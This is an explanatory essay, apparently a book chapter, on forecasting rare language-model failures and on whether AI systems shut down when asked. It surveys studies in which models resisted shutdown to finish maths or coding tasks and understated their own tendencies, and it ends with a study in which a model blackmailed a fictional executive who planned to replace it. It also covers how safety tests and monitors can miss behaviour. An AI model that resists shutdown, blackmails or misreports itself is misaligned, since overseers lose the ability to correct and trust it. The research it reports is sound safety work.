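In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) get more information from each test query. They start with the query's elicitation probability, the probability that a reply to it shows the unwanted behaviour. This is the response rate p(s), with failure as the behaviour. Two queries can both get a refusal in a test but have very different elicitation probabilities, such as one in 100 and one in a billion.

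They then concentrate on the highest values, because a few queries often account for much of the risk. A larger deployment is likely to include queries with higher values than any in the test. The highest value among 100,000 queries will be close to the level that one query in 100,000 exceeds. A test of 1,000 queries can't show that level, but it shows how quickly the values rise between the top 1% and the top 0.1%.

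Extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, offers a way to continue the trend. Under fairly general conditions, the largest values tend towards one of three patterns, and Jones and colleagues assume the one called the Gumbel distribution. They convert each elicitation probability p into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises. If S is the share of queries with a score above ψ, then for high scores

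ln S ≈ aψ + b,

where a is negative. They fit this straight line to the ten highest scores in the test. To forecast the highest score among n queries, they extend the line to S = 1/n and convert the score back into a probability.

On this line, −ln p shrinks by the same factor whenever n grows tenfold. Suppose one test query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 10⁻⁶, and one in 1,000 has at least 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4, and the method assumes it will keep shrinking by a third with each further tenfold increase in n.

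| Share of queries at or above this level | Elicitation probability |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 (measured) | 0.0001% |
| 1 in 1,000 (measured) | 0.01% |
| 1 in 10,000 (forecast) | 0.2% |
| 1 in 100,000 (forecast) | 1.7% |
| 1 in a million (forecast) | 6.5% |
| 1 in a billion (forecast) | 45% |

With these invented figures, a test that ran each of 1,000 queries once would almost certainly elicit no dangerous information. But the worst of a billion queries would elicit it nearly half the times it was run.

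### The worst query and the total

The highest elicitation probability among the n queries is what Jones and colleagues call the worst-query risk. They also forecast the aggregate risk, which is the probability of at least one failure when each query gets one reply:

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ).

These two risks can rank models differently. Suppose one model has a 0.001% chance of failing on each of a million queries. Its worst-query risk is 0.001%, but we should expect ten failures, and at least one is almost certain. Another model fails 90% of the time on one query and never on the rest. Its worst-query risk is 90%, but we should expect 0.9 failures. The first model does worse on the average reading of the criterion, and the second on the universal reading with a tolerance.

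Their third measure, behaviour frequency, is the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds a threshold such as 50%. It counts queries that produce the behaviour routinely, so it is zero for the first model and one in a million for the second.

### How accurate were the forecasts?

Jones and colleagues tested two groups of behaviours. The first was giving information about ten dangerous chemicals and nine biological topics. For each, a language model wrote 100,000 queries, and the researchers tested two Claude models and their base models. The second was choosing power-seeking, self-preservation or self-exfiltration (moving the model's own weights or other important information elsewhere) in multiple-choice questions. For these questions, the researchers used about 100,000 versions of the instructions that set up the model as an assistant.

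They used tests of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast worst-query risk for deployments of 10,000 to 90,000 queries, and aggregate risk for up to 500,000. The largest step for worst-query risk was a factor of 900, almost three orders of magnitude (a factor of 1,000). They compared the method with a log-normal baseline, which fits a bell curve to all the scores and so extrapolates from typical queries. The table gives the average error in orders of magnitude, where 1 means wrong by a factor of ten.

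| Forecast | Gumbel method | Log-normal baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous information: worst-query risk | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Dangerous information: behaviour frequency | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Dangerous information: aggregate risk | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Misaligned choices: worst-query risk | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| Misaligned choices: behaviour frequency | 1.05 | 4.10 |

The Gumbel method clearly beat the baseline, but its average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is a factor of about 50. For worst-query risk, 72% of its forecasts were within a factor of ten, rising to 86% when the researchers used 900 queries to forecast 90,000. If the 72% and the 1.7 average cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been wrong by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. Most of the probabilities were tiny, however, so even these errors averaged less than two percentage points. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates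 because they make a model look safer than it is. The method underestimated worst-query risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the baseline.

Most of the dangerous-information results concern the probability of one specific sentence or keyword, which researchers can calculate without sampling replies, though a model could give the same information in many other words. In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled replies from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked whether the keyword appeared anywhere. Forecasts of the worst-query risk were off by an average of 0.17 orders of magnitude, compared with 0.47 for assuming that the highest value in the test would also be the highest in deployment. When only the deployment set contained a query with more than a 50% chance of producing the keyword, the forecasts predicted this 75% of the time.

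### When the extrapolation fails

The method assumes that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues did not study changes in who uses a model or what they ask, and they simulated only people who don't adapt their queries to the model's replies. Someone deliberately searching for a one-in-a-million query may find it long before making a million attempts.

Once someone finds a query that gets dangerous information, other people can copy it. Suppose one query in a million works half the time. A billion random queries would include about 1,000 of these and produce about 500 failures. If one of them spread until it made up 1% of the billion queries, it would produce about five million failures.

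The forecast can be wrong even if the distribution stays the same. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) divides the forecast's error into parts. One part is noise from the particular test queries. With the settings that Jones and colleagues used, this noise usually makes the forecast too high, which may be why their forecasts were too high more often than too low. Another part comes from curvature, which makes the forecast too low if the true scores rise faster than the straight line and too high if they level off.

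The most worrying error occurs when the test contains no examples of a rare kind of input. Schwarzer and Niekum imagine that one prompt in 100 million is likely to make a model comply with a request it should refuse. A test of a million prompts would probably include none of these, while a deployment of ten billion would include about 100. If the model's scores on common prompts reveal little about its scores on the rare ones, no method that uses only the common prompts can predict the failures.

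Schwarzer and Niekum also tested the method on real user prompts labelled toxic in WildChat, a public collection. The behaviour they tested for was beginning a reply with an offensive word. The forecast underestimated the worst case for all eleven models they tried, whereas most of the errors Jones and colleagues found were overestimates. Schwarzer and Niekum suggest training the model to make its failures easier to forecast. A light version of this training cut the squared error on the toxic prompts to about a third, but they have tried the approach only on models with up to eight billion parameters.

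Zhou (2026), in *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, shows how easily a small sample can mislead researchers about extreme values. With 2,000 prompts, disturbing a model's input seemed to change the shape of the upper tail of its toxicity scores by 0.28 on the standard index. With 30,000 prompts, the difference was 0.009. After Zhou corrected for the scores' upper limit of 1, the tails of four models looked roughly Gumbel-like. This gives some support to the pattern Jones and colleagues assume, though toxicity scores are not elicitation probabilities. The paper is less reassuring about relying on a line fitted to ten points.

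### Measuring the rate for each query

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) extend the work of Jones and colleagues by estimating the probability of any harmful reply rather than of one chosen sentence. They first sampled 10,000 replies to each of 313 harmful queries. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose the most probable next piece of text, its reply was harmful for 1.6% of the queries. With random sampling, 74% of the queries got at least one harmful reply in 10,000. For Olmo-3-7B, the figures were 0.3% and 17.9%.

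The 74% figure uses an existential reading of runs, counting a query as a failure if even one reply is flagged, so it is very sensitive to the judge's errors. If a judge wrongly flagged one safe reply in 10,000, it would flag at least one reply on 63% of queries even for a model that never failed. Angell and colleagues acknowledge that their judge can make mistakes, so the share of queries with a real failure could be lower than 74%. The result still shows that testing only one reply per query can miss many failures.

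Importance sampling avoids the need to sample 10,000 replies every time. It samples from an altered version of the model that fails more often, then gives each harmful reply a weight that corrects for the alteration. If the original model is 1,000 times less likely than the altered version to produce a harmful reply, that reply counts as a thousandth of a failure. These estimates matched those from ordinary sampling but used 10 to 20 times fewer replies.

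Ordinary rewording greatly changed the rates. For one query, it raised the estimated probability that Microsoft's Phi-4 would give a harmful reply from about one in a million to 19%. The rate for one wording is therefore poor evidence of the rate for another wording of the same request.

Angell and colleagues then used 30% of 7,725 reworded queries to forecast the worst case among the rest, with good results. This was a fairly easy test. They split the rewordings at random, so most queries in the second group would have closely resembled some in the first, and the second group was only a little over twice as large.

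Importance sampling has a version of the missing-input problem. The estimate may leave out a kind of failure that the original model produces but the altered model rarely does. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) calls this under-coverage. A reply to the forum post *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts* illustrates a similar problem with a method that extrapolates from an altered model. If the alteration makes the model say "numbskull" more often but not "buffoon", the forecast for insults will miss "buffoon". Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, sample only from the original model and devote more computation to partial replies that seem likely to end in failure.

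Researchers also need a way to compare these estimates. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) proposes a scoring rule that can penalise underestimates more heavily than overestimates and still works when the estimated rate is exactly zero.

### What OpenAI reports

OpenAI now forecasts how often some unwanted behaviours will occur after release. *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes the method, which replays recent conversations with a new model in place of the old one. This also makes it harder for the model to recognise that it is being tested. The study used about 1.3 million conversations and tracked 20 behaviours, including disallowed content and deception. The median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5.

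In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues compare this simulation with a test made of prompts that had caused failures before. When a behaviour's rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction of change in 12 of 13 cases and the older test in seven. But for GPT-5.4, the simulation was no better overall than assuming each rate would be the same as the previous model's. Its worst forecast was too low by a factor of 21, mainly because the simulated environment differed from the real one.

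OpenAI says that the method can't be expected to measure behaviours that occur in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. At that rate, a billion messages would contain 5,000 failures. If a failure occurs once in ten million conversations, a simulation of a million has about a 10% chance of including it. OpenAI therefore continues to use adversarial tests for rare, severe risks. It also warns that past conversations may not match how people use a more capable model.

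Some published results don't give a failure rate for ordinary use. In its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI states that the model responds more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol to challenging requests from real use and from human testers. That comparison shows an improvement but not how often Astra will fail. OpenAI also reports that Astra went beyond its authorised target in 0% of cases in a new test, compared with 48% for Sol. The meaning of the 0% depends on the number of runs, since zero failures in 100 runs is consistent with a true rate as high as about 3%, and zero in 10,000 with one as high as about 0.03%. In a later note in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI cautions that the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings".

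### Should the criterion include a tolerance?

Testing can't confirm that a model meets the strict universal criterion, and most models probably don't meet it. A language model normally gives every possible next piece of text at least a tiny probability, so a dangerous reply is always possible unless other software blocks it. A grader who required a rate of exactly zero would fail both a model that gives dangerous information once in 100 requests and one that does so once in a billion.

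This is a good reason to replace "never" with a number. *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks*, from the research non-profit Alignment Research Center, makes a related argument. There are too many possible inputs for a search for bad ones to make us confident that a system will never behave catastrophically. The Center is more interested in estimating the probability of such behaviour without finding an input that causes it. Kim, Gu and colleagues show how much the choice of number matters. In a million harmful requests, a model that refuses 99.9% fails 1,000 times, and one that refuses 99.999% fails ten times.

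The main objection is that for high-stakes risks, as Jones and colleagues note, "even a single failure can be catastrophic". A tolerance of 0.001% still allows 10,000 failures in a billion requests, and a person who can keep asking needs only one.

The objection rules out only tolerances chosen because they looked small. Suppose a company will accept at most a 1% chance of even one failure in a billion dangerous requests. The failure rate then has to be below about one in 100 billion, since a billion requests at that rate produce 0.01 expected failures. This tolerance is based on the number of requests and the harm that one failure could do, so the company could accept a much higher rate for insults than for weapons.

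Nobody can test such a rate directly, because it would take about 300 billion clean runs. The company could instead add a second safeguard. If the model fails once in a million requests and a separate filter misses one in 100,000 of those failures, the combined rate is one in 100 billion. A few million clean runs could support the first figure. The second is harder to support, because the tester has to measure the filter on the kinds of dangerous reply the model actually gives. A request that gets past the model may also be unusually likely to get past the filter.

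A limit on the average rate isn't enough either, because it permits a rare query that gets a dangerous answer every time. The company therefore needs a second limit for the worst query, and must decide which rewordings and deliberate attempts it covers. The company can still tell the model to refuse every dangerous request, much as regulators combine a strict cut-in rule for cars with some accepted risk.

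## Shutting down when asked: from some cases to a general claim

Someone testing refusals may see no failures in thousands of runs and still have to estimate how many will occur later. With shutdown, researchers have already seen models fail the criterion "if someone asks the system to shut down, it would shut down", but they disagree about what general claim those failures support.

### Three versions of the criterion

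*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) treats shutdown as part of a broader property. A corrigible system cooperates when its makers try to correct it. It must at least tolerate their attempts to alter it or turn it off, and it must not manipulate or deceive them. It should have "a tendency to repair" broken safety measures, or at least report the damage. It must also preserve its makers' ability to correct it, even when it modifies itself or builds other systems.

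These requirements differ in strength. A single lie violates the rule against deception, but a system could leave one broken safety measure unreported and still tend to repair broken ones.

Soares and colleagues study shutdown on its own by imagining an agent with a shutdown button. The agent scores possible outcomes with a formula, called a utility function, and picks the action with the highest expected score. The formula must give the agent a reason to shut down when someone presses the button, but no reason to cause or prevent the press.

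Satisfying both halves of that requirement is hard. Suppose the agent's task is worth 10 points and there is a 50% chance that someone will press the button. By giving up one point of task value, the agent can lower that chance to 10% or raise it to 90%. If shutting down earns 4 points, lowering the chance gives an expected score of 8.5, against 7 for leaving the button alone. If shutting down earns 20 points, raising the chance gives 18.9, against 15 for leaving the button alone. If shutting down earns 10 points, leaving the button alone is best, with a score of 10 against 9.1 for lowering the chance and 9.9 for raising it. In their simplest model, Soares and colleagues match the two payoffs in this way to avoid incentives to prevent or cause the pressing, but they found no formula that meets all their requirements.

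*The shutdown problem* (Thornley, 2024) describes the agent's behaviour instead of its incentives. The agent should shut down when someone presses the button, should not try to prevent or cause the press, and should otherwise pursue its goals competently. The last condition matters because developers might reject an agent that was safe but useless. On Thornley's universal reading, a button would make the agent fully "shutdownable" if the button always worked, people always controlled it and the agent always responded.

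In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) replaces the button with any request to shut down and limits the first two conditions to "circumstances C".

| | Soares and colleagues | Thornley | Thorstad |
|---|---|---|---|
| On a request to shut down | Has an incentive to comply | Complies | Complies in circumstances C |
| Preventing the request | No incentive to do so | Doesn't try | Doesn't try in circumstances C |
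| Causing the request | No incentive to do so | Doesn't try | No rule against it |
| Systems the agent builds | Must obey shutdown commands too | No separate condition | No separate condition |
| The rest of the time | Maximises the score for its normal task | Pursues goals competently | Pursues goals competently |

Thorstad drops the rule against causing a shutdown request because an agent whose actions would lead to catastrophe might do well to encourage people to shut it down.

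### What "in circumstances C" changes

Thorstad adds the phrase because different shutdown behaviour may be desirable in different circumstances. For instance, if an agent is halfway through moving a company's customer records, the company may want it to finish the current batch before it stops. Anyone who uses the criterion has to specify C.

Thorstad fills it with circumstances in which the agent's actions would lead to an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction. He chooses these because he is assessing an argument about whether AI could cause such a catastrophe. Some people doubt that it could, since we could switch off a system that misbehaved. The usual answer is that it is difficult to design a competent agent that would let us switch it off.

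The narrower antecedent changes what counts as a violation. A model that keeps solving maths problems after a request to stop fails Thornley's version but not Thorstad's, because nothing catastrophic is at stake. The narrower antecedent also makes the claim of difficulty harder to support, because evidence that the general problem is difficult doesn't show that the catastrophic one is. An agent that shuts down whenever someone asks will also shut down when a catastrophe is coming, but an agent could shut down in catastrophic cases without doing so in all the others.

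Thorstad's version is a poor test criterion because nobody can stage a real existential catastrophe, and a system that never comes near one satisfies the criterion vacuously. It would also be a poor instruction for an agent. People often want to stop a system because they are unsure what it will do, and the agent may not know either. The cut-in rule for cars works because engineers can measure its conditions.

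A developer could instead fill in C with something the agent can check, such as whether the request comes from an authorised person. A test of that condition with only genuine requests would reward an agent for obeying anyone. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) gave agents programming tasks and hid 32 fake shutdown requests in the data each agent read. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrongly stopped for 26 of them and Qwen 3.8 27B for none. When the requests were genuine but the agents could not verify them, Qwen failed to stop 47.5% of the time on one set of tasks, and Gemini 4.0%.

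Microsoft's draft code of conduct prohibits the company's own models from resisting shutdown (Bishop, 2026, *Microsoft floats rules for its AI models as industry weighs slowdown*). The 37-page draft should guide the development of its models from 2027 (Revell, 2026, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*). A single act of resistance violates such a prohibition, however rare such acts are. But a ban on resisting is weaker than a duty to stop, because a model that misunderstands a request and carries on has arguably not resisted.

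### From "some situations" to catastrophe

Thorstad sets out what he calls the Empirical Argument in three steps. The table marks which systems and which situations each step covers.

| Step | Systems | Situations |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Some leading AI systems resist shutdown in some situations | Some current ones | Some |
| 2. Without substantial intervention, some leading future systems will probably do so too | Some future ones | Some |
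| 3. Without substantial intervention, some leading future systems will probably resist when their acts would lead to existential catastrophe | Some future ones | Catastrophic ones, with no word for how many |

The first step requires only that some AI systems resist shutdown in some situations, so a few well-documented cases are enough to establish it. Thorstad cites an experiment in which Claude 4 blackmailed a fictional supervisor who planned to shut it down. The second step assumes that future systems will resemble current ones unless developers intervene. Thorstad doesn't expect opponents to dispute either step.

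The third step has a different antecedent. If we know only that a system resists shutdown in some situations, we don't know whether any of those situations are catastrophic. Suppose there are 1,000 kinds of situation, ten of them catastrophic, and the system resists in 50 of the 1,000. If the ten were a random sample, there would be about a 60% chance that the system resisted in none of them.

They are not a random sample. An agent might resist more when it has a great deal to lose by stopping, or it might resist less, because a catastrophe would defeat most of its other goals and people asking it to stop would have strong reasons to offer. The argument needs evidence about how resistance changes as the stakes rise.

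It doesn't need a strong reading of "when", though. Reading it as "in at least one situation" is sufficient, because resisting shutdown in a single catastrophic situation would be bad enough.

Even if we accept all three steps, we can't yet conclude that a safe agent is difficult to design. The second and third describe what happens without substantial intervention, and some intervention might work. Supporters of the argument therefore also have to show that the known remedies fail.

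### Thirteen models and a list of maths problems

Thorstad looks most closely at a study by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues (2026), who gave thirteen leading models a list of maths problems. Partway through, the models learned that asking for the next problem would shut them down. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it still went on to answer later problems.

The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted shutdown in 88–95% of runs when they weren't instructed to allow it. Thorstad doesn't find this surprising, because the models had a task to complete and nothing indicated that shutdown would do anything except interrupt it.

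When the researchers told the models to comply with shutdown, the rate fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Telling Grok 4 to shut down even if this interfered with the task reduced its rate to 67%, and telling it that shutdown "should take priority over literally any other instruction" reduced it to 2%. Newer models have replaced all three, so these rates no longer describe the systems most people use.

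A team at Google DeepMind then clarified the strengthened request further. In tests of three leading models, resistance disappeared when the team explained how to carry out the shutdown. It also disappeared when the team said the reason for the shutdown was that a more capable system would replace the model. If a drive for self-preservation had caused the resistance, we would expect this news to increase it. The result suggests that the models had mostly been unsure which of two instructions to follow.

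### The same results under different readings

We can grade the three models on the claim "these models allow shutdown", treating the observed rates as true rates and weighting the models equally. Without an instruction, each model allowed shutdown in 5–12% of runs. With the first instruction, GPT-5 allowed it in 100% of runs, o3 in 98% and Grok 4 in 28%.

| Reading | Without an instruction | With the first instruction |
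|---|---|---|
| Every model, in every run | False | False |
| Every model, in most runs | False | False, because of Grok 4 |
| Most models, in most runs | False | True, for two out of three |
| More than half of all runs | False | True, with 75% |
| Generic: as a rule, with exceptions | False | Debatable |

With the first instruction, then, the claim is true on both majority readings but false on the universal one. The opposite claim, "these models resist shutdown", is also false on the universal reading, because GPT-5 never resisted after the instruction. It might still seem acceptable as a generic, because people can accept generics about dangerous properties that few members of a group have. One journalist could write the headline "AI models resist shutdown even when told to allow it", and another could write "AI models shut down when told to". Readers tend to take a generic to cover nearly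 every case, so either headline would mislead them about at least one of the three models.

The verdict also depends on whether the first column belongs in the test. If the criterion begins "if someone *asks* the model to allow shutdown", then merely announcing a shutdown doesn't meet the condition, and only the second column counts.

Three of the thirteen models (23%) resisted shutdown in most runs. The claim that "most leading models resist shutdown when they have no instruction to allow it" would require at least four more to have done so. Thorstad thinks that most of the results outside Grok 4 could count as evidence against widespread resistance.

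We could also treat the four wordings as four situations for Grok 4. It allowed shutdown in 5–12%, 28%, 33% and 98% of runs. With equal weights, its average is about 42%, and it passes a 95% threshold in one of the four situations. For a company that always used the strongest wording, only the 98% would be relevant.

Biyani and colleagues tested newer models on a much larger scale. They inserted shutdown requests into 50 tasks from each of two programming benchmarks and into 50 recorded sessions with real developers. Each model received six kinds of request at ten points in every task, for a total of 63,000 tests across seven models. This time the agents could check that a request came from a trusted operator. The table shows how often they failed to comply, in per cent.

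| Model | SWE-bench Verified | Terminal-Bench 2 | Developer sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 0.9 | 11.7 | 6.1 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 3.6 | 8.5 | 1.7 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.3 | 3.9 | 1.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.6 | 1.1 | 0 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.0 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0 |

All seven models fail the strict universal reading, because each failed to comply at least once. They easily pass a majority reading, and "these models shut down when asked" is a reasonable generic summary. If we require at least 95% compliance on each of the three sets, Qwen and DeepSeek fail. If we also require it for each kind of request, Kimi fails too, because it failed to comply with 7.4% of the developer-session requests that cited an emergency elsewhere in the company.

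The zeros in the last column are less conclusive than they look, because each model's 3,000 requests came from only 50 sessions. If some sessions are much more likely than others to provoke resistance, n in the 3/n formula should be 50, and up to about 6% of sessions could be of that kind.

The definition of compliance affects the figures too. In the developer sessions, nearly a fifth of the failures with an identified reason came from agents that agreed to stop and mentioned no unfinished work, but chose the option to postpone. The scoring rules counted these as failures, although a person reading the replies might have passed them.

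### Four reasons for caution, and a reply

Thorstad gives four reasons why the thirteen-model experiment provides little support for the third step of the argument. The maths task involved no risk of significant harm, let alone catastrophe. The experiment was one study of one task, and philosophers of science warn against drawing broad conclusions from a single study. The resistance that persisted despite an instruction came largely from Grok 4, which other researchers already considered unusually risky. Finally, the DeepMind team had eliminated resistance by making the request clearer.

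These are good reasons to reject a general claim that AI systems resist shutdown. They don't justify a guarantee that AI systems will shut down, because one counterexample refutes it. Grok 4 resisted in 2% of runs even when told that shutdown took priority over everything else, so a developer could not have promised that it would always stop when given that instruction. This holds even though twelve other models behaved better and the task was harmless.

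A defender of the guarantee can use the DeepMind result to narrow the antecedent. Perhaps the models always stop if the request is *clear*, and the request to Grok 4 wasn't clear enough. That could be true, but Martin's objection to unlisted exceptions applies unless the developer defines "clear" before the test. A demanding definition may also make the guarantee of little use in an emergency, when an operator has no time to explain how and why the system should stop.

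The newer results weaken three of Thorstad's four reasons. They cover many tasks, and every model failed at least once. One request in the developer sessions was simply to stop now and not continue the task, and Qwen failed to comply with it 18.2% of the time. In 60.8% of all failures in those sessions, the agent had already confirmed that the request was genuine, so doubt about who sent it can't explain them all.

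The first reason still applies, because these were ordinary programming tasks. Researchers could test the third step more directly by making the simulated consequences of continuing worse, from a wasted hour to serious harm, and recording whether resistance rises or falls. If resistance fell steadily towards zero, "some situations" would give little support to a claim about catastrophes. The argument would be much stronger if resistance stayed level or rose.

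### "A wide range" of goals

Since nobody can observe the catastrophic cases, many researchers rely on the theoretical argument that an agent with almost any task has a reason to avoid shutdown. As the computer scientist Stuart Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) names the general idea the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that some means, such as staying in operation, are useful for many different ends.

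Bostrom weakens his claim as he introduces the thesis. He first describes goals that "almost any intelligent agent" would be likely to pursue, because they help to achieve almost any final goal. In his more modest formal statement, these means help with "a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations", which implies that "many" intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. About self-preservation, he claims only that agents would care about it "to some degree" under a fairly wide range of conditions.

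"Almost any" is close to a universal claim, but "a wide range" doesn't specify a share. A shop can stock a wide range of cheeses and still have only a small fraction of all cheeses. So even if self-preservation helps with a wide range of goals in a wide range of situations, we can't infer that most agents would resist shutdown, or that any particular agent would.

Thorstad identifies two further gaps. First, an agent may have several goals, and one may be to respect what people want. Staying on might help it to fetch coffee, but if its owner has asked it to stop, the balance of its goals could favour stopping. Bostrom's thesis would have to cover whole sets of goals and explain how agents weigh them. Second, the argument has to apply to cases where the agent's acts would lead to catastrophe, which would set back many goals. Bostrom's thesis doesn't imply that the agent is indifferent to human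 welfare or that its other goals outweigh that welfare, so either claim would be a separate assumption.

To get from a range of goals to a probability, we need to know how likely each goal is. Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent, Sia, about whose desires we know nothing. Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar instead consider trained agents and, in effect, give equal weight to every set of rewards that fits an agent's behaviour in training. Thorstad explains how this leads to resistance. Suppose the agent faces a new situation in which one option is to shut down and another leads to a state it can keep returning to. Swapping the rewards of those two outcomes turns any set of rewards that favours shutting down into an equally likely set that favours carrying on, provided the agent cares enough about the distant future. The probability of shutting down is therefore at most one half, and it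 falls towards zero as we add more options that lead to such states.

The conclusion depends mostly on the equal weights, as it did for the falling glass. Thorstad objects that what a system learns in training carries over to new situations. A system that has learned not to steal garden snakes is unlikely to steal an albino snake, even if it has never encountered one and could misuse it in many ways. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) raises a similar objection to related work by Alexander Turner and colleagues, that we can infer little about how an agent will behave with the values it has from what would happen under most rearrangements of those values.

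Thornley's argument doesn't depend on such weights. He proves that, under certain conditions, an agent that prefers its shutdown button to stay unpressed will reliably try to prevent it from being pressed. He then argues that agents discriminating enough to be useful will "often" have a preference one way or the other. The first result holds whenever its conditions are met, but "often" doesn't specify the share of situations in which agents will have such a preference.

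Thorstad replies that the proof concerns agents nobody has yet asked to stop. His dog prefers eating something disgusting to not eating it, but drops it when told to. Similarly, an agent might prefer to keep running and still comply with a request to stop, because the request is evidence that continuing would be harmful, or because the agent cares about what people want. This is a good answer to the criterion's first condition, which applies once someone has made a request, but a weaker answer to the second, which forbids the agent from preventing requests. A dog that always drops food when told to may still learn to eat out of sight, and an agent that always complies with requests may likewise act to prevent them.

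## Behaviour that differs under test: when the condition is not really met

The shutdown results all come from staged requests. We can infer from them how a model would respond to a real request only if the test creates the situation that the criterion describes. A test may fail to do this because the tester only asks the model what it would do, without requesting a shutdown, or because the model recognises the request as part of a test and responds to being tested instead. In both cases, the tester records a result for "if someone asks the system to shut down", although the model responded to a different condition.

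### Asking a model what it would do

Many safety benchmarks are questionnaires that describe a situation in a few sentences and ask a language model what it would do, often with a short list of possible answers. In *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026) argue that the answers are poor evidence of how an agent built on the same model would behave.

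In their example, a company is about to replace an AI system that it uses internally. In the questionnaire version, the model reads that its weights will be retired tomorrow and that it can secretly copy itself, then has to say whether it will. An agent in that position would instead receive a jumble of messages about lunch, a fire-safety policy, gossip about a competitor and a cheerful email announcing the new version. The agent would have to notice the opportunity and work out the steps by itself.

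Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young group such differences under inputs, outputs, interaction and internal processing. An agent receives far more information than a model answering a questionnaire, and much of it is irrelevant. It builds its actions out of many small steps, such as searching a folder or running a command, and adjusts them as it sees the results. The software around it often supplies a memory and prompts it to plan. Questionnaire answers can predict an agent's behaviour only if none of these differences has much effect on it.

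They cite studies in which models usually refused harmful requests in a chat but often carried them out as agents. In another study, standard training on human feedback made a misaligned model behave well in chat tests but not in agentic tasks. They call the evidence preliminary, and it shows that answers and actions can differ, but not how often. They accept that a questionnaire may be a valid test of a chatbot, which only produces text. For agents, they want anyone who uses a questionnaire to show that it works, for example by training some models to have a known dangerous tendency and checking whether the questionnaire detects it.

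There are two obvious ways a questionnaire might reveal how a model would behave. The model might react to a description just as it would to the real situation. This is hard to believe, because small changes in wording often change a model's answers, and models can often tell a description from the real thing. Alternatively, the model might predict its own behaviour, which would require it to know its own tendencies and report them accurately. Researchers can check whether it does.

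### Do models know their own tendencies?

Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, checked this for nine models, three of which they ran both with and without step-by-step reasoning. They used nine behavioural evaluations, including PropensityBench and two based on τ²-bench, and divided each into conditions. In the sycophancy evaluation, for example, each condition is an exam subject, and the behaviour is giving up a correct answer when the user pushes back. They measured how often each model showed the behaviour in each condition, collected predictions of those rates, and calculated the correlation between the two. A correlation of 1 means the predictions rise and fall exactly in line with the measured rates, and 0 means they don't track them at all.

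| Basis for the prediction | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| The model's answer about itself, given a short description | 0.04 |
| Its answer about AI agents in general, given the same description | 0.16 |
| Its answer about itself, given its measured record in other conditions | 0.19 |
| A separate model's answer, given the same record | 0.28 |
| The model's answer about itself, given the exact test questions | 0.24 |
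| Its answer about AI agents in general, given the exact test questions | 0.28 |
| Other models' answers about themselves, given the exact test questions | 0.35 |
| Other models' measured behaviour | 0.53 |

The gap between 0.24 and 0.28 is small enough to be chance, so it doesn't show that general answers are better. But a model with special knowledge of itself should do clearly better when the question is about itself, and these models didn't. Their answers also fitted other models' behaviour (a correlation of 0.25) almost as well as their own (0.27). Blandfort and Pawar conclude that the models have a theory of how AI assistants behave, probably learned from text about them, but little knowledge of their individual tendencies. The newest models they tested, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, were not detectably better at this.

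In the capability evaluation, only about 4% of the reliably measurable variation was specific to a model, so each model had almost nothing individual to know about itself. The share was as high as about 97% on the evaluations based on τ²-bench. In those agentic evaluations, the models may instead have done badly because they saw only the opening state and a long interaction is hard to forecast.

A correlation also doesn't measure whether predictions are too high or too low overall. A model that predicts 1%, 2% and 3% where the true rates are 10%, 20% and 30% gets a perfect correlation, but its answers would mislead a tester who wants to know whether the rate stays below 5%. The actual errors also made the models look better than they were. On the six evaluations where a high rate is harmful, estimates based on a description were 15 percentage points lower when the question was about "you"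 than when it was about AI agents in general. On PropensityBench, the models underestimated their own rates by an average of 42 points.

A model's statement that it would never do something is therefore weak evidence that it wouldn't. The best predictor in the table doesn't involve asking the model, although it requires measurements of other models in the same conditions. Blandfort and Pawar acknowledge that they could not detect whether models had recognised the evaluations as tests. If any models did and behaved better as a result, they might have scored badly even though they had correctly predicted their ordinary behaviour.

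### Blackmail in a fictional company

The best-known example is the blackmail experiment that Anthropic published in 2025. Claude Opus 4 managed email for a fictional company and learned from the messages that an executive planned to shut it down and was having an affair. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) reprints passages in which Anthropic describes how Claude then threatened to reveal the affair to the executive's wife and superiors. Models from other companies did the same, in up to 96% of runs. Anthropic knew of no such case in real use.

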